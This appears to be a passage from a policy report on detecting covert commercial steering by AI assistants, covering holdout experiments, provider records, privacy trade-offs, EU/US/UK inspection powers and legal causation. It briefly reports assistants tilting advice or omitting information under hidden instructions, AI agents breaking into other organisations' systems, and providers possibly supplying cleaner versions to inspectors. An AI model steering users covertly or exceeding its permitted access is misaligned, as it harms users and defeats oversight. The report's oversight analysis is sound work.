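Suppose again that half of all users are inexperienced savers, and that the savings assistant's tilt is six points for them and zero for everyone else. If only a fifth of donors are inexperienced, the donated conversations will show an average tilt of 1.2 points, which implies 12,000 diverted savers when the true number is 30,000. Recruiting more donors of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias. The researcher could give the inexperienced donors more weight, but she would need to know what share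 of all users are inexperienced, and perhaps only the provider knows that.

Donated conversations also lack a baseline, so they are probably most useful as realistic test material. A tester could replay them with the banks' names swapped, just as Jain and colleagues generated new replies with and without each student's history.

Privacy limits what researchers can do with real conversations, since people discuss relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Removing all the text would protect them, but Zhao and colleagues observe that it can also remove what is being studied. For example, the length and timing of a message don't show which bank the assistant recommended. Publicly shared chats avoid some of these problems, and *ShareChat* (2025) compiles 142,808 of them from five platforms. But people choose which chats to publish, and few would share an ordinary answer about savings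 accounts.

CSMaP's *Beyond Red Teaming* argues that companies should build chat donation into their products, which would improve the samples and reduce researchers' legal risks. This would help researchers get chats from people who are willing to donate but give up halfway. It would not persuade those who don't want to share their chats, and the company would control what the donated files contained.

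### The records a provider should keep

Reports and donations can show what an assistant told people, but seldom why. To learn why, an investigator needs the provider's records. In the WhatsApp case, outsiders could examine the hidden instructions after they had disappeared, partly because Saltman's company had saved a copy of all 545 help pages. Outsiders won't have a copy of a company's contract with a bank.

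To reconstruct what happened to the savers, an investigator would need at least the following:

| Record | What it could establish in the savings example |
|---|---|
| System prompts and other hidden instructions, with dates | Whether an instruction favoured the partner, and for how long |
| Each model version, with its settings | What the model that savers used would say with and without the instruction |
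| Ranking incentives, including training rewards and the weights used to order products | Whether recommending the partner earned a higher score |
| Commercial agreements | What the bank paid for, and whether payment depended on recommendations |
| Results of experiments, including abandoned ones | How far the change moved recommendations, and what managers knew |

System prompts are the easiest of these to keep and can be revealing. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One told the assistant to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". Other such instructions, such as orders to deny being an AI, had nothing to do with advice, so the 40% figure does not estimate how many products steer their users in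 the sense used here.

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen silently, so a model with the same name may behave differently a month later. The provider should therefore keep old versions in working order, along with any web pages or product lists that the assistant consulted. Otherwise, an investigator could read the instruction about the partner bank but would have to guess its effect at the time.

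The records also have to be trustworthy. A provider could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each record with an outside body on the day the record was made. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if the record were later changed. This would not expose a contract that the provider never recorded. Outsiders would also need a legal right to obtain the records.

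One objection is that a duty to keep experiment results punishes the companies that run experiments, because a provider that never measures the effect of its partnership has no embarrassing figures to preserve. This is a serious problem with relying on the records companies happen to create, and the best argument for requiring some measurements.

### Holding back a random share of users

The most useful measurement is a *holdout*, in which the provider serves a random share of users a version without the feature under study. Suppose the savings assistant leaves out the partnership instruction for 1% of its traffic, or 10,000 conversations a year. It would recommend the partner in about 2,000 of those, and in about 227,700 of the other 990,000. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance, is

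√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 10,000 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 990,000) ≈ 0.0040,

or 0.4 percentage points. The 3-point gap is therefore about 7.5 standard errors from zero. If the instruction had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion trials.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 points, or 22,000 to 38,000 diverted people per million users. The outside audit, with 2,940 answers per version, gave a much wider range of 9,000 to 51,000. The holdout also uses real questions from real users, with their memories and long conversations intact, and shows what an unsteered assistant actually told 10,000 people. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

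A holdout can also measure effects on people's behaviour. WhatsApp could have withheld the instruction about regulators from a random share of locked-out users and later surveyed both groups. A difference in the proportion who had complained to a regulator would show the instruction's effect, even though nobody could say which users would have complained without it.

The right holdout size depends on traffic. If an assistant answers 10,000 savings questions a year, a 1% holdout would contain only 100 conversations, and the standard error would be about 4 points, which is larger than the tilt. The provider would need a much larger holdout or several years of data. If the assistant remembers its users, the provider should also assign each user permanently to one version, because a user who switched would carry the effects of one version into the other.

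Like any comparison with the same model, a holdout works better for features that a provider can switch off than for tilts that training produced. A provider also can't hold back a tilt it doesn't know about, although comparing each new model with its predecessor might reveal that something had changed. Features such as warnings about suicide or fraud should be exempt, because nobody should lose them for the sake of a measurement.

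### When nobody can read the conversations

Keeping evidence of harm can conflict with keeping users' secrets. Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, reports that Meta began introducing private conversations with its Meta AI assistant in May 2026. Meta says that it processes these messages in a secure environment that even the company can't access, does not save them by default, and makes them disappear when the user leaves. (Meta AI is separate from the support chatbot that had the hidden instructions.)

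People have good reasons to want an assistant that keeps no record of their conversations. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the donated conversations, and health was the most common topic. Someone asking about an illness or a debt should not have to create a permanent record to get an answer. But if such an assistant steered her, she would have no transcript to donate and an investigator would have none to examine, unless she had copied the conversation before leaving.

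The conflict is limited because most of the records in the table above contain nothing about users. Meta could make every conversation unreadable and still keep its system prompts, model versions and commercial agreements. A tester could also question the assistant in incognito mode and save the answers herself. But making conversations unreadable would remove the evidence of what real users asked, what the assistant told them, and how many it affected.

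Aggregate counts can replace some of that evidence. The holdout comparison needs only the number of conversations and the number of partner recommendations in each group. Software inside the secure environment could add to these totals and then discard the text. It could also add random noise so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was in the count. Noise of about ten recommendations would shift the holdout's rate by only 0.1 points. But somebody has to decide beforehand what to count, and a count of bank recommendations would not show that the assistant had stopped mentioning withdrawal charges.

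A secure analysis room is more flexible, because approved researchers can run new analyses on stored conversations without removing them from the room. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes a study by researchers from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI that used such a room. The study released only aggregated results, with a threshold of 100 users. This protects individuals, but such a threshold would also hide an omission affecting 60 people with an unusual pension. The method doesn't work for incognito chats, because it requires stored conversations.

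Privacy-preserving summaries can uncover problems nobody thought to count. Anthropic's Clio, which Dai and colleagues describe, groups similar conversations and uses the company's model, Claude, to label each group. It might reveal, for example, that thousands of people were asking how to delete an account without a phone. It would be less likely to reveal the savings tilt, because the diverted savers' conversations look like everyone else's and would fall into the same group. The provider also runs the system, so outsiders would have to trust its grouping and labels.

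As a cruder compromise, a provider could delete conversations after, say, 90 days, but stop deleting them if an audit or a cluster of reports suggested a problem. Even then, it could keep only a random sample. A sample of 10,000 savings conversations would measure a 23% recommendation rate to within about 0.8 points, while leaving 99% of users' conversations out of the archive. But hidden steering may take years to surface, and by then the provider would have deleted the transcripts from the early months.

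For a known risk such as a paid partnership, counts from a holdout seem best, because they measure the effect precisely and expose almost no private information. Analysis rooms and summaries are better for finding omissions that nobody anticipated, but they expose more. For incognito chats, only the counts would remain, and nobody could check them against the conversations afterwards. An independent inspector would therefore have to examine the counting software before it ran and confirm that the provider was using the version she had approved.

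## Regulators' and researchers' rights to inspect

Unlike an outside tester, an inspector with legal powers can read the provider's contract with the bank, run the assistant with and without a hidden instruction, and check that the software counting recommendations works. In practice, her access depends on who she is, which assistant she is investigating and which law she suspects the provider of breaking.

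### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the inspector can do | What she could learn about the savings assistant | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read contracts, hidden instructions and internal test results | Whether somebody ordered the tilt or paid for it | Whether the instruction worked |
| Queries | Question chosen versions of the assistant in large numbers | Whether removing the instruction lowers recommendations from 23% to 20% | Whether real users ask similar questions |
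| Logs | Count the answers that users received | That 230,000 people received the partner's name, and when | How many would have received it anyway |
| Live experiments | Compare random groups of real users | That the tilt diverted about 30,000 people, and what they did next | Where the tilt came from, if nobody ordered it |
| Model internals | Examine and alter the model's inner workings | Whether training left a preference for the partner | How many people that preference affected |

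The same levels of access apply to omissions. In the WhatsApp case, outsiders have seen only documents. With query access, they could test whether the chatbot followed the instruction about regulators, and with logs they could count how many locked-out users received an incomplete answer. They would need a live experiment to find out whether fewer people complained as a result.

Deeper access is not always more useful. An inspector who had the whole model but no logs might find a bias toward the partner bank without knowing whether it had affected 300 savers or 30,000. Access to the model's internals matters most when the documents show no wrongdoing, because a bias produced by training may leave traces only in the model. Finding such traces, as Pradhan and colleagues did, is still closer to research than to routine inspection.

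Logs can be used to measure a change precisely without establishing its cause. Suppose the partnership began on 1 July, and the inspector compares 500,000 savings conversations from before that date with 500,000 from after it. If the share recommending the partner rose from 20% to 23%, she could measure the rise to within about 0.16 percentage points. But the partner might also have raised its interest rate in July, or the provider might have released a new model. She would need queries or an experiment to rule those explanations out.

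### Assistants covered by the Digital Services Act

The EU's strongest inspection rights apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use the Act to demand OpenAI's internal data.

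It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million users of its search function. Many conversations involve no web search. If a saver asks which account to choose and the model answers from its training, OpenAI could argue that this part of the service falls outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has tested that argument.

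Other assistants come under the Act because they are part of a larger service. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode belong to Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that the Italian regulator referred both features to the Commission in April, after newspaper publishers complained. Grok is built into X, another designated platform. WhatsApp's designation in January 2026 concerned its public Channels, so it may not cover the support chatbot with the hidden instructions. Anthropic's Claude, a separate service, was not among the services the Commission designated in August.

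### What Articles 40, 69 and 72 allow

Under Article 40, the Commission or the national regulator where the company is established can demand the data it needs to check compliance. It can also make the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This would let a regulator ask OpenAI how it tests whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers.

Article 40(4) gives academics and other non-commercial researchers access to internal data if a national regulator has vetted them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Under detailed rules in force since October 2025, they can request data such as the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. A vetted researcher could therefore ask for the results of a holdout if the company had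 run one.

The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. Biased voting advice fits easily, since the Act lists negative effects on electoral processes. The savings tilt fits less obviously, though the Act also lists negative effects on consumer protection. A researcher would probably have to argue that paid recommendations threatened consumers generally, because a regulator might see a case involving one bank's 30,000 customers as an ordinary commercial dispute.

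AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation, made one of the first requests under these rules. It asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI Overview. By September 2026, AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access for this investigation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Google's logs are a much better source for this than outside testing, because a tester cannot see whether other users clicked on a link.

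Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that anyone can see on the service's interface, without the vetting required under Article 40(4). It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot, whose answers don't exist until somebody asks a question. If those answers count as publicly accessible, the article could protect outside auditors from terms of use that forbid automated collection.

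The Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 69, its officials can inspect a company's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms and business practices. Article 72 lets the Commission supervise a company on a continuing basis, order access to its databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts and make it preserve documents. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, after the assistant produced sexualised images of real people. Later that month it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

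None of these articles expressly lets an authority order a new experiment on live users. An inspector can obtain the results of a holdout experiment the provider has already run, but otherwise has to rely on queries and logs.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. It found that the paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had verified, and that X's public record of advertisements lacked essential information. It also found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by automated means, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

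The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its advertising record and researcher access. In February 2026, X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court. The American government had condemned the fine, and in December 2025 it barred five Europeans from the country. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and leaders of organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation.

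AlgorithmWatch has also accused X of blocking its research into nonconsensual sexual images generated with AI. The Commission's decision established that it will punish a company for obstructing researchers, but it came two years after the formal investigation began. That delay makes the right less useful in practice, since the savings assistant would have diverted 60,000 people in that time.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

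The EU changed the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It delayed the duties for high-risk systems but strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Provision | Who is subject to it | Access | Position in December 2026 |
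|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents and written answers | Enforceable since 2 August |
| Article 92 | The same providers, if documents are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk | Queries and further technical access, including source code | Enforceable since 2 August |
| Article 74 | Providers of high-risk systems | Documentation and data, with source code as a last resort | Most underlying duties start on 2 December 2027 |
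| Article 75a | Providers of assistants that the AI Office supervises | Documents, inspections and access to the system | In force |

Articles 91 and 92 would be of limited use against the savings assistant because they exist to check a model provider's own duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most powerful models, managing systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among those risks, but in the context of large-scale harm. A $50 loss caused by an instruction in one product probably wouldn't justify a full evaluation of the underlying model.

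Article 74 lets national authorities examine the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, and obtain source code if it is necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. But a savings assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes tools that assess creditworthiness and price life or health insurance, not ones that recommend accounts. Even if a system is on the list, there are few duties for inspectors to check it against today. Under the final text of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

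The new Article 75a is the most promising. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts the AI Office in charge of assistants whose provider also developed the model, and of those that are part of a designated platform or search engine. The Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, inspect the company's premises, and make it keep data. It can do this before opening a formal investigation, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. A consumer group with a suspicious audit result could therefore complain without finding an injured saver.

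Article 75a also gives the AI Office the general powers of a product-safety authority, which include acquiring products under a cover identity. This should let officials question an AI assistant from ordinary-looking accounts and compare its answers with those of the version the provider supplied for inspection. A company would then find it much harder to recognise official testers and deceive them.

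The AI Office's power to inspect is limited. If a company builds its savings assistant on somebody else's model, the national authority is usually in charge instead. The AI Office must also be looking for a breach of the AI Act, most likely of the ban on manipulative techniques, and the savings tilt would be a weak case under that ban. The Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. According to the Omnibus's preamble, authorities need the company's consent to use evidence gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse. An official who found the contract with the bank might therefore be unable to pass it to colleagues who could act on it.

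### The first requests to AI providers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, a Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) for *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and fine the company for ignoring that one.

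Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered security, outside evaluators' access to models, and how companies monitor use after release. More than 30 firms also received questions about copyright. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

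Some lawyers argue that those incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during research and testing. That argument would not cover the savings assistant, which the public already uses. But none of the questions reported so far concerns steering, and there is no sign that the AI Office has ordered a model evaluation under Article 92.

### American demands for information

The Federal Trade Commission can send a company a *civil investigative demand*, a kind of subpoena, when it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct. The demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

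Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can study an industry by ordering companies to answer specific questions in a written report. It does not need a complaint or a suspect, so these orders may be the best American tool for harms that nobody has noticed. In September 2025, the FTC sent them to seven companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, and asked how they measured and monitored harm to children and teenagers. It could use a similar order to ask every large provider how often its assistant recommends paying partners, with and without the payment.

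An FTC order under section 6(b) depends on the companies' own figures. It isn't designed to let officials log in to a model and run their own tests, although they can question an assistant from outside like anyone else. If a provider answers "our partnership has no measurable effect," the agency would need enough technical knowledge to ask how many conversations the provider compared.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS and ABC, also reports that the investigation began that summer and that the agency planned to seek information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the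 investigation told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify.

The demands concern security incidents and safeguards, but also cover marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. Investigators might use those to compare the companies' promises with their conduct, as the FTC would in a case about an undisclosed partnership. No one has yet reported that the inquiry extends to steered advice.

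### Ofcom's powers in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has unusually practical powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can make a company carry out a test, remotely watch the company's systems operate, and appoint an expert to report on them at the company's expense. But the Act covers only certain services, mainly those on which users share content and those that search multiple websites, and the duties it imposes concern illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, but it would have much less basis for investigating an AI system's savings recommendation.

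The Financial Conduct Authority might be more useful for that, because it can demand documents from the banks it regulates, including the partner bank's copy of the contract. From the contract, it could learn what the bank paid for, even if it had no power over the assistant's provider, but not how the assistant's answers had changed.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Providers object that inspection would expose trade secrets. A hidden instruction or the method for ranking products may be commercially valuable, and a leak could help competitors or people trying to manipulate the assistant. EU law addresses this concern with confidentiality duties and limits on access. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request if granting it would endanger security or confidential information, but the company must propose another way to provide suitable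 data. The AI Act allows access to source code only when it is necessary and easier checks have not been enough.

These protections seem adequate for a search for steering, which seldom requires the provider's most valuable secrets. An inspector can compare two versions of an assistant on the provider's own computers without copying either. She may, however, need to see the contract with the bank. She can read it in confidence, but the provider should not be able to refuse her access because the contract exists. The size of the tilt also does not deserve protection as a trade secret from the people it affected.

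Privacy is a stronger objection to giving inspectors logs. The random samples and secure rooms described earlier would address much of this concern, since the inspector could leave with only a table showing how often each version recommended each bank. This works less well for omissions, because someone may have to read the conversation to judge what the assistant should have mentioned. Those investigations therefore need smaller samples and stricter controls.

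### Political misuse and scarce expertise

A government that can inspect an AI assistant can also use that power to pressure the company that makes it. Officials might demand thousands of documents from a company whose model criticises the president, then drop the matter when the answers become friendlier. There is some reason to worry about this in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had published critical research on X, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation. Curi notes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so the agency is close to the White House.

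European regulators face a similar accusation, mostly from American politicians who call the Digital Services Act censorship. Access by independent researchers helps, because the government does not choose all the questions and cannot keep embarrassing answers to itself. Courts can provide another check. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an on-site inspection under Article 75a, the judge must ensure that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. But the judge cannot question the need for the investigation or demand the AI Office's file, and only the EU's courts can review whether the Office's decision was lawful.

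The least controversial safeguard would be to limit inspectors to measurable questions and publish their methods. An official has much less room for politics when asking whether payment changes an assistant's recommendations than when asking whether the assistant is objective. Officials could still be political in choosing which companies to inspect.

Agencies may also lack qualified staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. National authorities have also started slowly. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight EU countries had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their point of contact.

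The EU's AI Office can make up for gaps in its own expertise by appointing outside experts and auditors and consulting a scientific panel of 60 specialists. It can recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. Researchers can fill some of the gap, but they are short of money and data themselves. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a circular problem in which researchers need money to pursue data, but funders want them to have the data before awarding a grant.

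Checking for a small commercial tilt should be easier than evaluating whether a powerful model could help with a cyberattack, because an inspector who has both versions and a fair sample of questions can compare the versions with ordinary statistics. Getting the office to make time for these checks may be harder. An office of this size will naturally investigate an AI agent that hacked another company before it investigates $50 losses, so routine checks for steering may need their own staff and money.

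### Access that could expose a three-point tilt

Inspectors need to be able to open an inspection without first identifying an injured user. An outside audit, a cluster of complaints or random selection of a company should be enough. Their rights should cover every widely used assistant that gives advice, whether or not a particular answer involved a web search. Before announcing its interest, the authority should have an order ready requiring the provider to preserve the relevant records, including old model versions in working order.

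The inspector should then draw a random sample of real savings questions herself, so that the provider can't select the ones with the most flattering answers. Suppose she draws 20,000 and puts each to the assistant twice, once with the partnership instruction and once without it. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier outside audit, she would measure the three-point gap to within about 0.7 points. Her estimate for a million savers would be between 23,000 and 37,000 people diverted, a much narrower range than in the smaller outside test and about as precise as a year of the 1% holdout. She could do this even if the provider had never run a holdout.

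She also has to know that the provider gave her the right version. If the logs show that users received the partner's name 23% of the time, the supposedly identical version should produce it at about the same rate on her sample. A result of 20% would be about ten standard errors too low, suggesting that the provider had supplied a cleaner version or left something out. Anonymous questions from ordinary accounts would provide a second check.

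This procedure works if there is an instruction to remove. If training produced the tilt, the inspector would need earlier versions of the model, the right to swap banks' names in real questions, and perhaps access to the model's internals. If the cause were still uncertain, the authority should be able to order a temporary holdout, with exceptions for safety features. European regulators might already be able to obtain a holdout by agreement, because Article 75b lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding. But a provider with something to hide has little reason to offer that commitment.

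Finally, the authority should be allowed to send its evidence to consumer and financial regulators, under the same confidentiality rules and without the provider's consent. It should also publish the size of the gap, the dates and the method. The savers could then learn that the assistant had diverted about 30,000 of them, while the contract and everyone's conversations stayed private.

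## Proving causation when the victims cannot be identified

Suppose an inspector's findings become public, and a saver who chose the partner bank on the assistant's advice sues the provider for the $50 she lost. She can prove that the provider tilted the assistant's answers and that about 30,000 people lost money as a result. But courts normally require a claimant to prove that the wrong caused her own loss. In American and English civil cases, she must show that it more likely than not did.

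Her chance of being one of the 30,000 follows from the *relative risk*, which is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the rate without the exposure. In the savings example, it is 23% ÷ 20%, or 1.15. Under simple assumptions, the *probability of causation*, meaning the chance that one person's outcome was due to the exposure, is

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = 0.15 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 13%.

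Dividing the 30,000 diverted savers by the 230,000 people who received the recommendation also gives 13%. A court that judged the claims one at a time would therefore reject all 230,000. It would be right to reject 200,000 of them, but the provider would pay nothing for $1.5 million of harm. More data would not help, because a large holdout can put the three-point gap beyond reasonable doubt but can only make the 13% more precise. The mortgage borrowers with the leaked memo have the same problem, although each may have lost $10,000.

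The rule also lets a small change in the assistant's recommendations greatly change what the provider owes. If the assistant recommended the partner to 39% of savers, it would divert 190,000 people and cost them $9.5 million, but the provider would owe nothing because each claimant's probability of having been diverted would be just under 49%. At 41%, the harm would be $10.5 million, but the provider would owe $20.5 million because all 410,000 recipients could claim $50 each.

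### Why courts look for a doubled risk

The probability of causation passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. American courts came to rely on that threshold in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, because examining a tumour seldom reveals its cause. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, can show that a chemical makes a cancer more common, which lawyers call general causation. A court also has to decide whether the chemical caused a particular patient's cancer, which is specific causation. Freedman and Stark's *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (2012) points out that epidemiologists developed their methods to answer only the general question.

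A doubled risk seems to connect evidence about a group to proof about an individual. If exposed people develop a disease at more than twice the usual rate, more than half of the exposed patients would not have developed it otherwise. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists American decisions that use this threshold. Schachtman Law also cites a 2009 federal appeals ruling that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk. Some countries' insurance schemes apply the same test to cancers that workers blame on their jobs, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*.

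The threshold has several known flaws, many of which *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains to American judges. One is that a relative risk is an average. In an example the guide quotes, the relative risk is 5 for a tenth of the population and 1.1 for everyone else, which gives an average of 1.5. The probability of causation is 80% for the first group and 9% for the second, but a court that saw only the average would assign 33% to everybody.

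The savings tilt could be just as uneven. Suppose all 30,000 people the assistant diverted came from a group of 100,000 anxious savers, and the tilt raised the share of that group who received the recommendation from 20% to 50%. Of the 50,000 who received it, 60% would have lost money because of the tilt, so all 50,000 could win their claims. The provider would have done the same total harm as before, but would owe $2.5 million instead of nothing.

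A claimant can also improve her odds by ruling out other explanations. Green and colleagues describe a disease that has a genetic cause in half of the cases that would occur without the exposure. A patient who can exclude the genetic cause needs a relative risk of only 1.5 to reach 50%. A few courts have accepted this reasoning. It would rarely help a saver, because she would have to rule out the reasons behind 170,000 of the 200,000 recommendations that an unsteered assistant would have made anyway. A saver who had told the assistant that she never visits branches might manage this if branches were the partner's main attraction, but few people will have said anything so helpful.

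The formula can fail entirely when an exposure makes an outcome happen earlier. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early, her twin dies later but before the study ends, and the other pair survive. With one death in each group, the relative risk is 1 and the apparent probability of causation is zero, even though the exposure shortened a life. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess rate as the probability of causation. A study could likewise miss the harm from an assistant that persuaded people to replace their phones a year early, if the study ran until everyone else had replaced theirs.

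Most importantly for steering, the 13% is a minimum, because it assumes that the tilt only moves people towards the partner. Suppose it moved 50,000 savers towards the partner and 20,000 away. The assistant would still recommend the partner to 230,000 people, but the probability of causation would be 50,000 ÷ 230,000, or 22%. A holdout could not distinguish between the two cases, because it never shows the answers the same person would get with and without the tilt. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, makes the general point that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show that causation is unlikely.

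The total loss is much more certain than the individual probabilities. If the 20,000 savers who were moved away from the partner each gained $50, the net loss is still $1.5 million. A court can therefore know what the provider cost its users as a group without knowing the chance that it harmed any particular user.

### Why a court cannot simply rerun the conversation

Putting the saver's question to the assistant again, without the tilt, cannot prove that the tilt changed the recommendation. Legal scholars who study AI class actions illustrate the problem with a brokerage firm's chatbot. The firm must put its customers' interests first, but the chatbot recommends the products that earn the firm the most far more often than it should. Even an unbiased chatbot would recommend those products to some customers, and this one gives the same customer different answers on different occasions.

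The random variation makes a single rerun almost worthless. If an unsteered assistant would recommend the partner bank to any saver with a probability of 20%, a court that reran all 230,000 conversations would get a different bank in about 184,000 of them. It might conclude that the tilt had diverted that many people, when the true number is 30,000. Most of those answers would have changed through random variation alone, as they did when researchers put identical shopping queries to ChatGPT.

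A provider could save the random numbers behind each answer and reuse them in the rerun. That would make the result repeatable but not necessarily meaningful, because the link between a particular random number and a particular word depends on arbitrary choices by the programmer. An equally good program could turn the same number into another bank's name. A court can't rerun the user either. If the assistant had asked her a different question, nobody knows what she would have typed, and her reply might have changed the rest of the conversation.

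Another problem is *model multiplicity*: several models may give equally good advice overall but treat individuals differently. Two unsteered models might each recommend the partner to 200,000 savers but agree on only 150,000 of them. For the 100,000 savers who got the recommendation from only one model, what the assistant should have said would depend on which model the court chose. The problem is larger if training caused the tilt, because there are many ways to train a model without it, than if the court only has to delete a hidden instruction.

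Rerunning one saver's conversation a thousand times with each version is more useful, because it replaces the average with her own rates. If the partner came up 5% of the time without the instruction and 15% of the time with it, her relative risk would be 3 and her probability of causation 67%. A few savers might win this way, but to decide a $50 claim the court would need the old model, the saver's full conversation and whatever the assistant remembered about her.

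Scholars call it a *probabilistic wrong* when some members of a group have suffered an ordinary, complete injury but nobody can tell which ones. They distinguish it from an *aggregate wrong*, which exists only when many people's cases are added together. For example, a company might train a model on thousands of obscure authors' books without permission. Removing any one book would not change the company's revenue, so no single author could claim a share of the profit, but removing them all would make the model unsellable.

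The savings tilt is a probabilistic wrong because 30,000 people are each $50 short. Covert political steering can be a probabilistic wrong too, but it can also raise a second problem. If an assistant changes 10,000 votes and that decides a ballot, nobody can identify the voters it influenced, and even a voter who could prove that it changed her mind could not say that her vote decided the result. Sharing money among probable victims would do little to solve this second problem.

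### Paying everyone a share

Under *proportionate damages*, the defendant pays for the total harm, and everyone who may have suffered it gets a share. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this for mass toxic exposure in 1984. In the brokerage example, the chatbot recommended the high-profit products to 5,000 customers, while an acceptable one would have recommended them to 4,000. The court would divide the losses of the extra 1,000 customers among all 5,000, so each would receive 20% of one customer's full loss. In the savings example, each person would receive $6.52 ($1.5 million divided by 230,000). Each mortgage borrower would receive about $1,304.

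Under proportionate damages, the provider pays for the harm it caused, and the amount no longer jumps at 50%. It would pay $9.5 million at 39% and $10.5 million at 41%. This works only if proportionate damages replace the old rule both above and below 50%. If claimants could recover full damages above 50% and a share below it, companies would on average pay for more than the harm they caused.

The people who lost $50 would still be $43.48 short, and 200,000 others would receive money for a loss they never had. The court would also have to accept an estimate. With the 1% holdout described earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the number of diverted savers is 22,000 to 38,000, so the fair share could be between $4.78 and $8.26. Disagreement over the baseline could change the share more. If an unsteered assistant would have recommended the partner to 22% of savers, each share falls to $2.17.

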